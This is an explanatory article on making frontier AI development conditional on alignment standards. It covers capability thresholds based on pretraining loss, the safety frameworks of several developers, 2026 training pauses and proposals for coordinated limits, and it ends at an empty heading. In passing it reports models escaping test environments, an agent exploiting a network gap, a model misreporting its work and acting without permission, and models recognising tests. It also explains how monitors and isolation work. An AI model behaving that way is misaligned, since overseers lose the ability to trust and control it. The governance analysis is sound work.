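# Alignment standards as a condition for building more capable AI: what such a regime would require

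## What it means to require rules before more capable AI is built

Some people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence want developers to meet agreed standards before they build systems more capable than the ones they already have. The standards would cover development, testing and monitoring, and above all alignment, which is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. The idea applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which are built by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers would have to show that they had met the standards before going further, but supporters disagree about who should judge this, what evidence developers should provide, and what should count as building a more capable system.

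### Where a gate could stand

A gate is a point in developing or deploying a model that the developer may not pass without meeting stated conditions. Where to put a gate depends on how developers build models.

A frontier model begins as a very large set of random numbers. In pretraining, the developer adjusts those numbers over weeks or months of computing so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the other methods in use mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of this one process. Developers can measure progress in pretraining by the pretraining loss, which is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. The error on each piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next.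 Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the loss. A model with a loss of 1.6 has a perplexity of about 5, which means its average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely continuations.

A regime could require developers to meet alignment standards before pretraining starts or partway through. In 2023 OpenAI raised both possibilities, writing that independent review before training might become important and that the public needed standards on when a developer should stop a training run. Checks this early would have little evidence to rely on. Before the run, evaluators could examine only the model's predecessors and a forecast. Halfway through, they would have a loss figure and a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, and tests of its behavior would reveal little about how the finished model will act.

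In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards the outputs that score well. This training turns a text predictor into a system that can write software or run a long project. The model can also learn bad habits, such as satisfying the grader without doing the work. A gate could stand between rounds of this training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wanted outside evaluators to assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models, which would provide evidence for the decision at such a gate.

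Then the company starts using the model internally, often before the public knows that it exists. This internal deployment matters more than it once did because the work now includes AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At least one developer has restricted use at this stage. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic only has to wait, without proving anything about the model, and can use it for other internal work in the meantime.

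Most people would expect a gate at release, because it resembles the approval of a drug or an aircraft. A gate can also come after release; OpenAI's 2023 list included standards for pulling a model from production use.

Rules that apply only at release leave a large gap because they do not cover models while they are still inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, according to the company's account in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), was "an internal-only research prototype and was never intended for public release". Release rules, however strict, would not have applied to that prototype. They also would not apply to a model used only to help build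 its successor. If each generation of AI builds the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, a flaw in one model can shape the design of another before anyone outside the company has seen either. Thieves can also steal a dangerous model as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

An earlier check has less evidence to go on, but by the time of a later one the developer has already run more of the risk. A check at release is also far easier to enforce, because outsiders can see a release but can't see internal use. That is one reason Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

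### Five questions, and one invented model

At whatever stage of development a requirement applies, it has to specify five things: what it measures, what the developer must show, who decides whether the developer has shown enough, who verifies the facts, and what happens if the developer fails.

In an invented example, a company called Alder has just trained a model called Alder-4. The rule that applies to Alder measures capability by pretraining loss on a sealed set of texts that an outside body holds. The capability threshold, the level at which added requirements apply, is a loss of 1.60. Alder-3 had a loss of 1.66, so the requirements did not apply to it. Alder-4 has a loss of 1.57, so Alder may not use it for AI research until the company has met the requirements.

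The condition is a test of a safeguard, meaning a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Alder runs software that monitors its models. Testers tell a copy of Alder-4 to slip hidden flaws into the company's code in 100 different ways, and the software must catch at least 95 of the attempts. It catches 88. Alder goes to the five-person panel that decides such cases and argues that most of the 12 misses were trivial.

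Meanwhile, two embedded evaluators have checked the records and confirmed the 1.57 figure. They also find that Alder's engineers had used 30 of the 100 attempts to tune the software, which then caught all 30. It caught 58 of the 70 it had not seen before, or 83%. The panel refuses approval. Under the rule, Alder must keep the model out of research work, though its staff may study it and repair the monitoring, and it may try again with 100 fresh attempts. Five weeks later the software catches 96 of them, and the panel gives its approval. The next threshold is 1.50.

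Each of these answers prevents a different problem. If Alder picked the texts for the measurement, it would pick hard ones, because here a developer gains by looking less capable than it is, whereas developers usually want to score high on benchmarks. If no figure were fixed in advance, the hearing on the 88% result would become a negotiation. If Alder judged the result itself, it would be ruling on its own product with competitors close behind. Without the evaluators, the panel would have considered the 88% result without knowing about the 83% one. If failure had no consequence, Alder could go on to build a more capable model despite the 83% result.

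The example also has a gap that refining the procedure would not fix. The test measures whether Alder would catch Alder-4 misbehaving, not whether Alder-4 is inclined to misbehave, which is much harder to test.

### What a gate is not

A gate opens only when there is enough evidence, whereas a fixed-length pause ends on a set date. Under a six-month pause, Alder could put its model to work on the first day of the seventh month whether its software caught 96 attempts or 58. The 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months on the largest training runs had this problem. Amodei thought at the time that the pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. Models were then too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) objected to pauses for a different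 reason, arguing that halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position looks like a blunder. A gate avoids Amodei's objection because the time has a stated purpose. But it is less predictable than a pause, since nobody can tell Alder in advance whether it will be held up for five weeks or five years.

Unlike a gate, which allows development once certain conditions are met, a permanent ban has no conditions that would lift it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bans and gates can overlap. If a prohibition's text states what would lift it, it is a gate with demanding conditions. A gate is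 also effectively a ban while nobody knows how to meet its conditions.

A developer that is only required to publish its results can go ahead with more capable AI whatever those results are. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity measurements in November 2026, competitors learned its results, but no company had to stop its next training run. Publication is still useful, because a rule that can block training has to be based on some number that outsiders can see.

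Much of the 2026 debate uses the word "pacing", which is broader than any of these. It means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, whether through gates or through other means, such as a yearly cap on the growth of computing power. Amodei's version is close to a gate, since companies keep training but take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Leicht complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Until that changed, Leicht expected opponents to accuse supporters of aims they did not have, and supporters to promise benefits that would never arrive.

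### From 2023 to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement

OpenAI's 2023 proposals went beyond standards for stopping a training run. The company wanted independent audits before release, suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and thought that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. In a follow-up, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. It wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that. The frontier safety frameworks that emerged from 2023 were more modest, with each developer publishing its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.

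The subject regained prominence in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier".

The open letter from frontier lab employees, reprinted in full by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is fewer than 200 words long. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that capabilities will then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need the option to slow down, so that it has time to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight. But every company and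 country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, they say, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" with which people could control the pace of automated AI development.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on the day of publication, with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total rose to 1,224 a day later and had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signers were a small share of all staff. One rough count quoted by thezvi, which used company sizes from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. But they included many senior people.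 Amodei signed, as did the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Signers from OpenAI included Pachocki, the chief research officer Mark Chen and the head of safety Saachi Jain. Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed. Willison's later account adds Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. SpaceX's AI company, formerly xAI, was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

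The signers asked for tools that somebody could later use to answer the five questions, which their statement does not address. They did not ask for an alignment standard or an immediate slowdown. The limited request probably explains why so many people signed, because they wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google came closest to describing the gap in the Alder example, writing that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

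Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, found the text too weak. He thought security measures and oversight would be of little use once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest. Some readers also read more into the text than it said. In *STATEMENT*, US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) gave the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" as a reason for backing it, although the signers had not asked for mandatory rules.

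### September to November 2026

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

On 12 September the chief executives made their positions public, all within nine hours. Amodei published the essay, which proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to at once. The second was common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and the third was an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. By Berkowitz's account, Elon Musk of SpaceX replied first, writing that "Dario is right". Altman then agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump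 official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the talk was a bid to capture the regulators or an election stunt.

The White House took a looser approach. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

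On November 22, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits, which could rest partly on perplexity (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added the principle that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing past each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quoted this principle in *People must remain in control of the future* and dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The same day, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. The legal version of Anthropic's 14-day wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks,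 from November to January.

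## The view that each developer should set its own conditions

A developer can set its own conditions without anyone's permission. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, almost two years before California became the first American state with a law on frontier models. Supporters of this approach think acting early matters, because an imperfect rule already in place when a dangerous model appears is more useful than a better one that a legislature is still drafting.

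They also argue that nobody else knows enough to decide in time. In early August 2026, OpenAI's staff spent a few days testing its unreleased model Astra, and on the night of 6 August they concluded that it might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. The next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A public agency would first have had to learn that Astra existed, then get access to it and find people who could interpret the test results.

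Companies can also revise their own rules in weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) argues that risk governance in such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", where "exportable" means that others can borrow whatever works. OpenAI keeps its voluntary rules separate from its legal duties for a similar reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what Californian and European law require, which leaves the company free to go further in its own Preparedness Framework.

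### From threshold to decision

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. Most follow roughly the same sequence, which is easiest to see in OpenAI's.

The company first names an ability that could lead to severe harm and describes the level at which it would start to worry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical for models that could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

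Then the company tests the model, starting with automated tests because they cost little to run. If the results are worrying, it brings in experts for a closer look. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, since a model that underperforms in testing will look safer than it is.

Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI has to put the matching safeguards in place. For High, they must be ready before release. For Critical, they are also required during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In the Alder example, an outside body held the test texts, a panel judged the result and embedded evaluators checked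 the records, whereas under this framework OpenAI does all three jobs.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and tests for early warning signs, so that it has time to prepare a response before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, staff review a safety case before release and, for models that could speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

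Anthropic has moved furthest from the pattern. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a roadmap of the safeguards it plans to build and periodic risk reports on the dangers its models pose with existing safeguards in place. The policy also sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It replaces a fixed list of safeguards for each threshold with an overall argument about risk, which is more flexible but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has fallen short.

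Most of these thresholds and safeguards concern misuse. The biological thresholds exist because a person might use a model to make a weapon, and the usual safeguards are refusal training, software that blocks dangerous requests, and security against theft. Alignment gets less attention. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's decision in 2025 to give prominence to misaligned models in internal use, but noted that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also didn't state how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the essay concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind describes its approach to models that might resist human control as exploratory. Anthropic's risk reports do cover sabotage by the model itself.

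A threshold of this kind measures a model's capabilities, whereas alignment concerns how it tends to behave. Under OpenAI's framework, a deceptive model that is poor at hacking, biology and AI research would not reach any threshold.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the requirements for their level. In October 2024 the company reorganised the policy around named capability thresholds, each with required safeguards, and retained the promise to pause. As late as May 2025, in version 2.2, it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

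Anthropic made smaller changes in between, which it lists in a public log. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. In May it narrowed the security standard that its next models would have to meet. The only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the threats covered by the standard were highly sophisticated, state-compromised ones, and the change excluded a wider group. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

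Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, when it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and much of what had been binding on Anthropic became a recommendation to everyone. A narrower version of the pause remained in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, called this the most significant update to the policy so far. It disappointed some outsiders, who had understood the old policy as a promise to stop regardless of what others did, and who said that Anthropic employees had described it to them that way.

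Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show the risk was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first version. A single company probably could not provide the security needed at the highest levels without help from the state. The policy itself also argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

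These are reasonable grounds for changing the policy, and they are also an argument against relying on conditions that developers set for themselves. Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop on its own, and it concluded before it had to keep that promise that stopping alone might make things worse. If that is right, the same reasoning applies to every other developer.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

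OpenAI paused work several times, first after the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold until smaller experiments produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did not state how much evidence would be enough.

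The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It said the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Outsiders could confirm a good deal about the break-in but very little about the pause. METR and the research group Redwood Research each published an independent investigation of the break-in. OpenAI had begun treating the problem as a security incident on 5 July, 16 days before it told the public, and the account of what it then switched off, and for how long, comes only from OpenAI.

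The Astra decision in August is the clearest case of a framework working as its writers intended. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, test results and expert assessments suggested that the model might have crossed it, and restrictions followed within a day. The company monitored every use of Astra as an agent and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Eleven days later, many research tasks were still waiting for secure environments, though some training continued. It is hard to judge from outside whether this amounted to the halt the framework required. OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it was writing the specification for adequate safeguards as it went along.

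In September, OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) pointed to a different trigger, described in OpenAI's own incident report. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task had found a gap in the network controls around its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

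A monitor detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the task. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of about eleven days. Outsiders could check some of the website incidents, because the agencies concerned issued their own statements, and the evaluator Transluce reported an attempted hack of the Department of Education that OpenAI had not confirmed. No outsider could check the escape or judge whether the new safeguards justified restarting.

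OpenAI also added a check before wider internal use, which release rules do not cover. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, announced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" of Astra. Lehane presented it as one of several measures for a more capable model, but gave no pass mark and did not mention anyone outside OpenAI who would see the results.

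OpenAI published more in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the arrangement in detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

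OpenAI places its alignment-evaluation gate just before internal deployment because that is when the model leaves isolation. Employees then use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure. Some of the tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of real programming work inside OpenAI to see how the new model would have behaved. The company also tests monitorability, meaning how well people or tools can tell from a model's outputs and reasoning what it is doing. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board committee. The most capable models also undergo outside testing before public release. OpenAI has not published the cost of the gate, and outsiders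 know mostly what the company has chosen to describe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each of its methods has limits.

The decision that looked most expensive concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Jain as saying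 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is the best evidence for letting developers set their own conditions. A developer gave up a planned product because of alignment results, before the public had used it and apparently without anyone forcing it to. The failures Jain described aren't among the abilities the Preparedness Framework tracks, so OpenAI seems to have applied a standard beyond its published thresholds. That is to its credit, but it also means that nobody outside the company knew what the standard was, and both news reports depended on Jain for the reasons. A company that judged the same results good enough would have launched in October, and the public would probably never have heard about the argument. The record of announced stops therefore can't show how often a developer releases a doubtful model.

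On the day the news broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a more formal proposal, which was to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, as an aspiration.

### Whether a company can bind itself

The obvious objection is that whoever writes a rule can rewrite it, and is most likely to do so when the rule becomes burdensome. Anthropic's changes in May 2025 and February 2026 fit this worry, as does OpenAI's revision in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported a divided reaction to the new version.

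The companies reply that a policy written before anyone had seen the models it covers was bound to need correcting, and that they make their changes openly. Under the conditions in its competitor clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards at a protective level. Anthropic argues that its risk reports and outside reviews make it more accountable than a promise it could not sensibly keep. Revisions can also tighten the rules, as OpenAI's did in August when it introduced monitoring and isolation requirements that went beyond its existing framework.

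That reply is partly fair. Publishing a change lets people complain about it but not prevent it. The tightening in August came after a break-in at another company, when OpenAI was under heavy pressure to do more, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would do without that pressure and with a rival about to launch.

The argument from knowledge is also incomplete. It shows that a developer's staff should help design the tests, and probably run many of them, but not that the developer should decide whether the results are good enough. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for its restraint but objected to letting a private company decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

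OpenAI does not really disagree. Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory requirements, complemented by voluntary standards. In the meantime, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September.

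## The view that developers should agree common limits

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after concluding that a careful developer who stops alone may let a less careful one set the pace of development. If the leading developers all stopped at the same point, none of them would fall behind the others. Supporters of common limits therefore want the companies to agree on where to stop before any of them gets there.

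OpenAI makes the same argument from its own experience. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and that it said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". In April, Altman had already predicted in *Our principles* (2026) that there would be periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work". By October the idea had spread. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described a new push for limits on how smart a language model may be, which people debated at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders.

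### OpenAI's two proposals

In his proposal of 22 November, Jakub Pachocki argued that surprising capabilities emerge mainly as models get better at predicting text, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared scale even when AI systems do much of the development work. He offered OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reproduced the central paragraph. There, Pachocki predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear as log-perplexity (pretraining loss) falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. That is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. He does not know what the capabilities will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse in this range, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability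 to recognise that it is being tested.

Pachocki then asks that, by the time anyone first uses such models, developers have shared norms for evaluating them, attacking the safety cases written about them, and telling the public what they find. He also asks developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The industry would set one such limit first and, he hopes, use it as the pattern for later ones. The range of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast of when new abilities will arrive, not a limit Pachocki proposed.

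On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a broader case. They believe AI should leave people in control of the future, and they give this as the reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the best systems. They want to keep the benefits of competition while adding two principles.

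One proposal is that limits on superintelligence relative to people should change over time. In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. A second proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

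The two proposals differ on what would allow developers to go past the limit. Pachocki would require an advance in what people can understand and monitor, whereas Altman and Brockman would require a demonstration that safeguards are in place. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, and a rival called Birch have both reached the limit, and Alder develops a better way to monitor its models. If the condition is a scientific advance, Alder's method could allow both companies to continue, even though Birch has not shown that the method works on its own model. If each developer has to demonstrate its own safeguards, Alder could continue alone and would have a reason to keep the method secret. An agreement would have to settle this, probably by requiring companies to share safety methods and then show that they work on their own models.

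Neither proposal gives the number at which the first limit would apply. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, and that they left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They did not say how society would decide this. It is unclear how a limit "relative to people" would follow from perplexity, since a model's prediction error has no obvious human equivalent.

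Downes complains that the principles amount to no limits at all. This is about right if the developers decide when a limit may rise, because they could raise each limit as they approached it, but it is too harsh if someone independent decides.

OpenAI's staff answered some of the criticism by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal. One such criticism came from Davidmanheim, who pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard, and Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" allows for it. But Davidmanheim also objected to how the companies would negotiate. He argued that a company acting in good faith does not leave its competitors to explain why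 a proposed rule must change to be fair to them.

Ajeya Cotra of METR was more encouraging. She called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around and hoped that other companies would publish theirs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so. He noted that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete metric of its own.

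Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objected to limits on models in general. He argued that researchers would keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force, so models could improve very quickly once it lifted. If China then stole those methods, he expected the slowdown to end suddenly. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. His objection is a serious problem for any agreement that stops training but lets research continue.

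### The 2023 plan for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett had worked out a more detailed scheme three years earlier in *Coordinated pausing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023). It has five steps that frontier developers should follow when one of them finds that its model has a dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons.

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. An outside body could write the tests and leave the developer to run them.
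2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and does not release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models. They might hear directly from the company, from a public announcement or from a third party.
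4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model and protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and puts adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledged several difficulties with this scheme. A pause is so disruptive that only a serious result should trigger one, but a threshold set too high would miss dangerous models. They left open where to set the threshold and which models count as "similar". Companies can't restrict a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have a copy. The scheme therefore asks participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

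The plan had some expert support. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cited, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This supports a company pausing because of its own model, but the question did not cover pausing because of a competitor's model, which is the new and more demanding part of the plan.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, carrying out the second and fourth steps by itself. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic, Google and the others would also have received a warning and stopped work on any similar models of their own, but no agreement required them to stop.

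Another difference is that OpenAI's common limits could erase a company's lead, while coordinated pausing can preserve it. Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch. Under coordinated pausing, if Alder's model fails a test and Birch's models count as similar, both companies pause for six months and Alder keeps its lead. Under a common limit, Alder reaches the limit first and waits there while Birch catches up, so its lead may be gone by the time the limit lifts. The leading company therefore has the most to lose from a common limit, and the companies behind it have more reason to sign. Any dispute about how to adjust the perplexity figures is partly about which company has to stop first.

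Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the plan. In another, developers agree collectively to pause under stated conditions. In a third, a single auditor tests several developers' models under contracts that require all of them to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

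OpenAI's common limits are a form of collective agreement with a different trigger. Developers would stop when they reached a certain level of general ability, whether or not a test had found anything dangerous. That gives earlier warning, but it could also halt a harmless model. OpenAI has not said whether the agreement would be a contract. This matters because, as Alaga and Schuett pointed out, a developer that breaks a legally binding commitment could face liability, whereas a scheme without monitoring or enforcement depends on goodwill. They suggested protecting whistleblowers, or giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

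### The White House Accord

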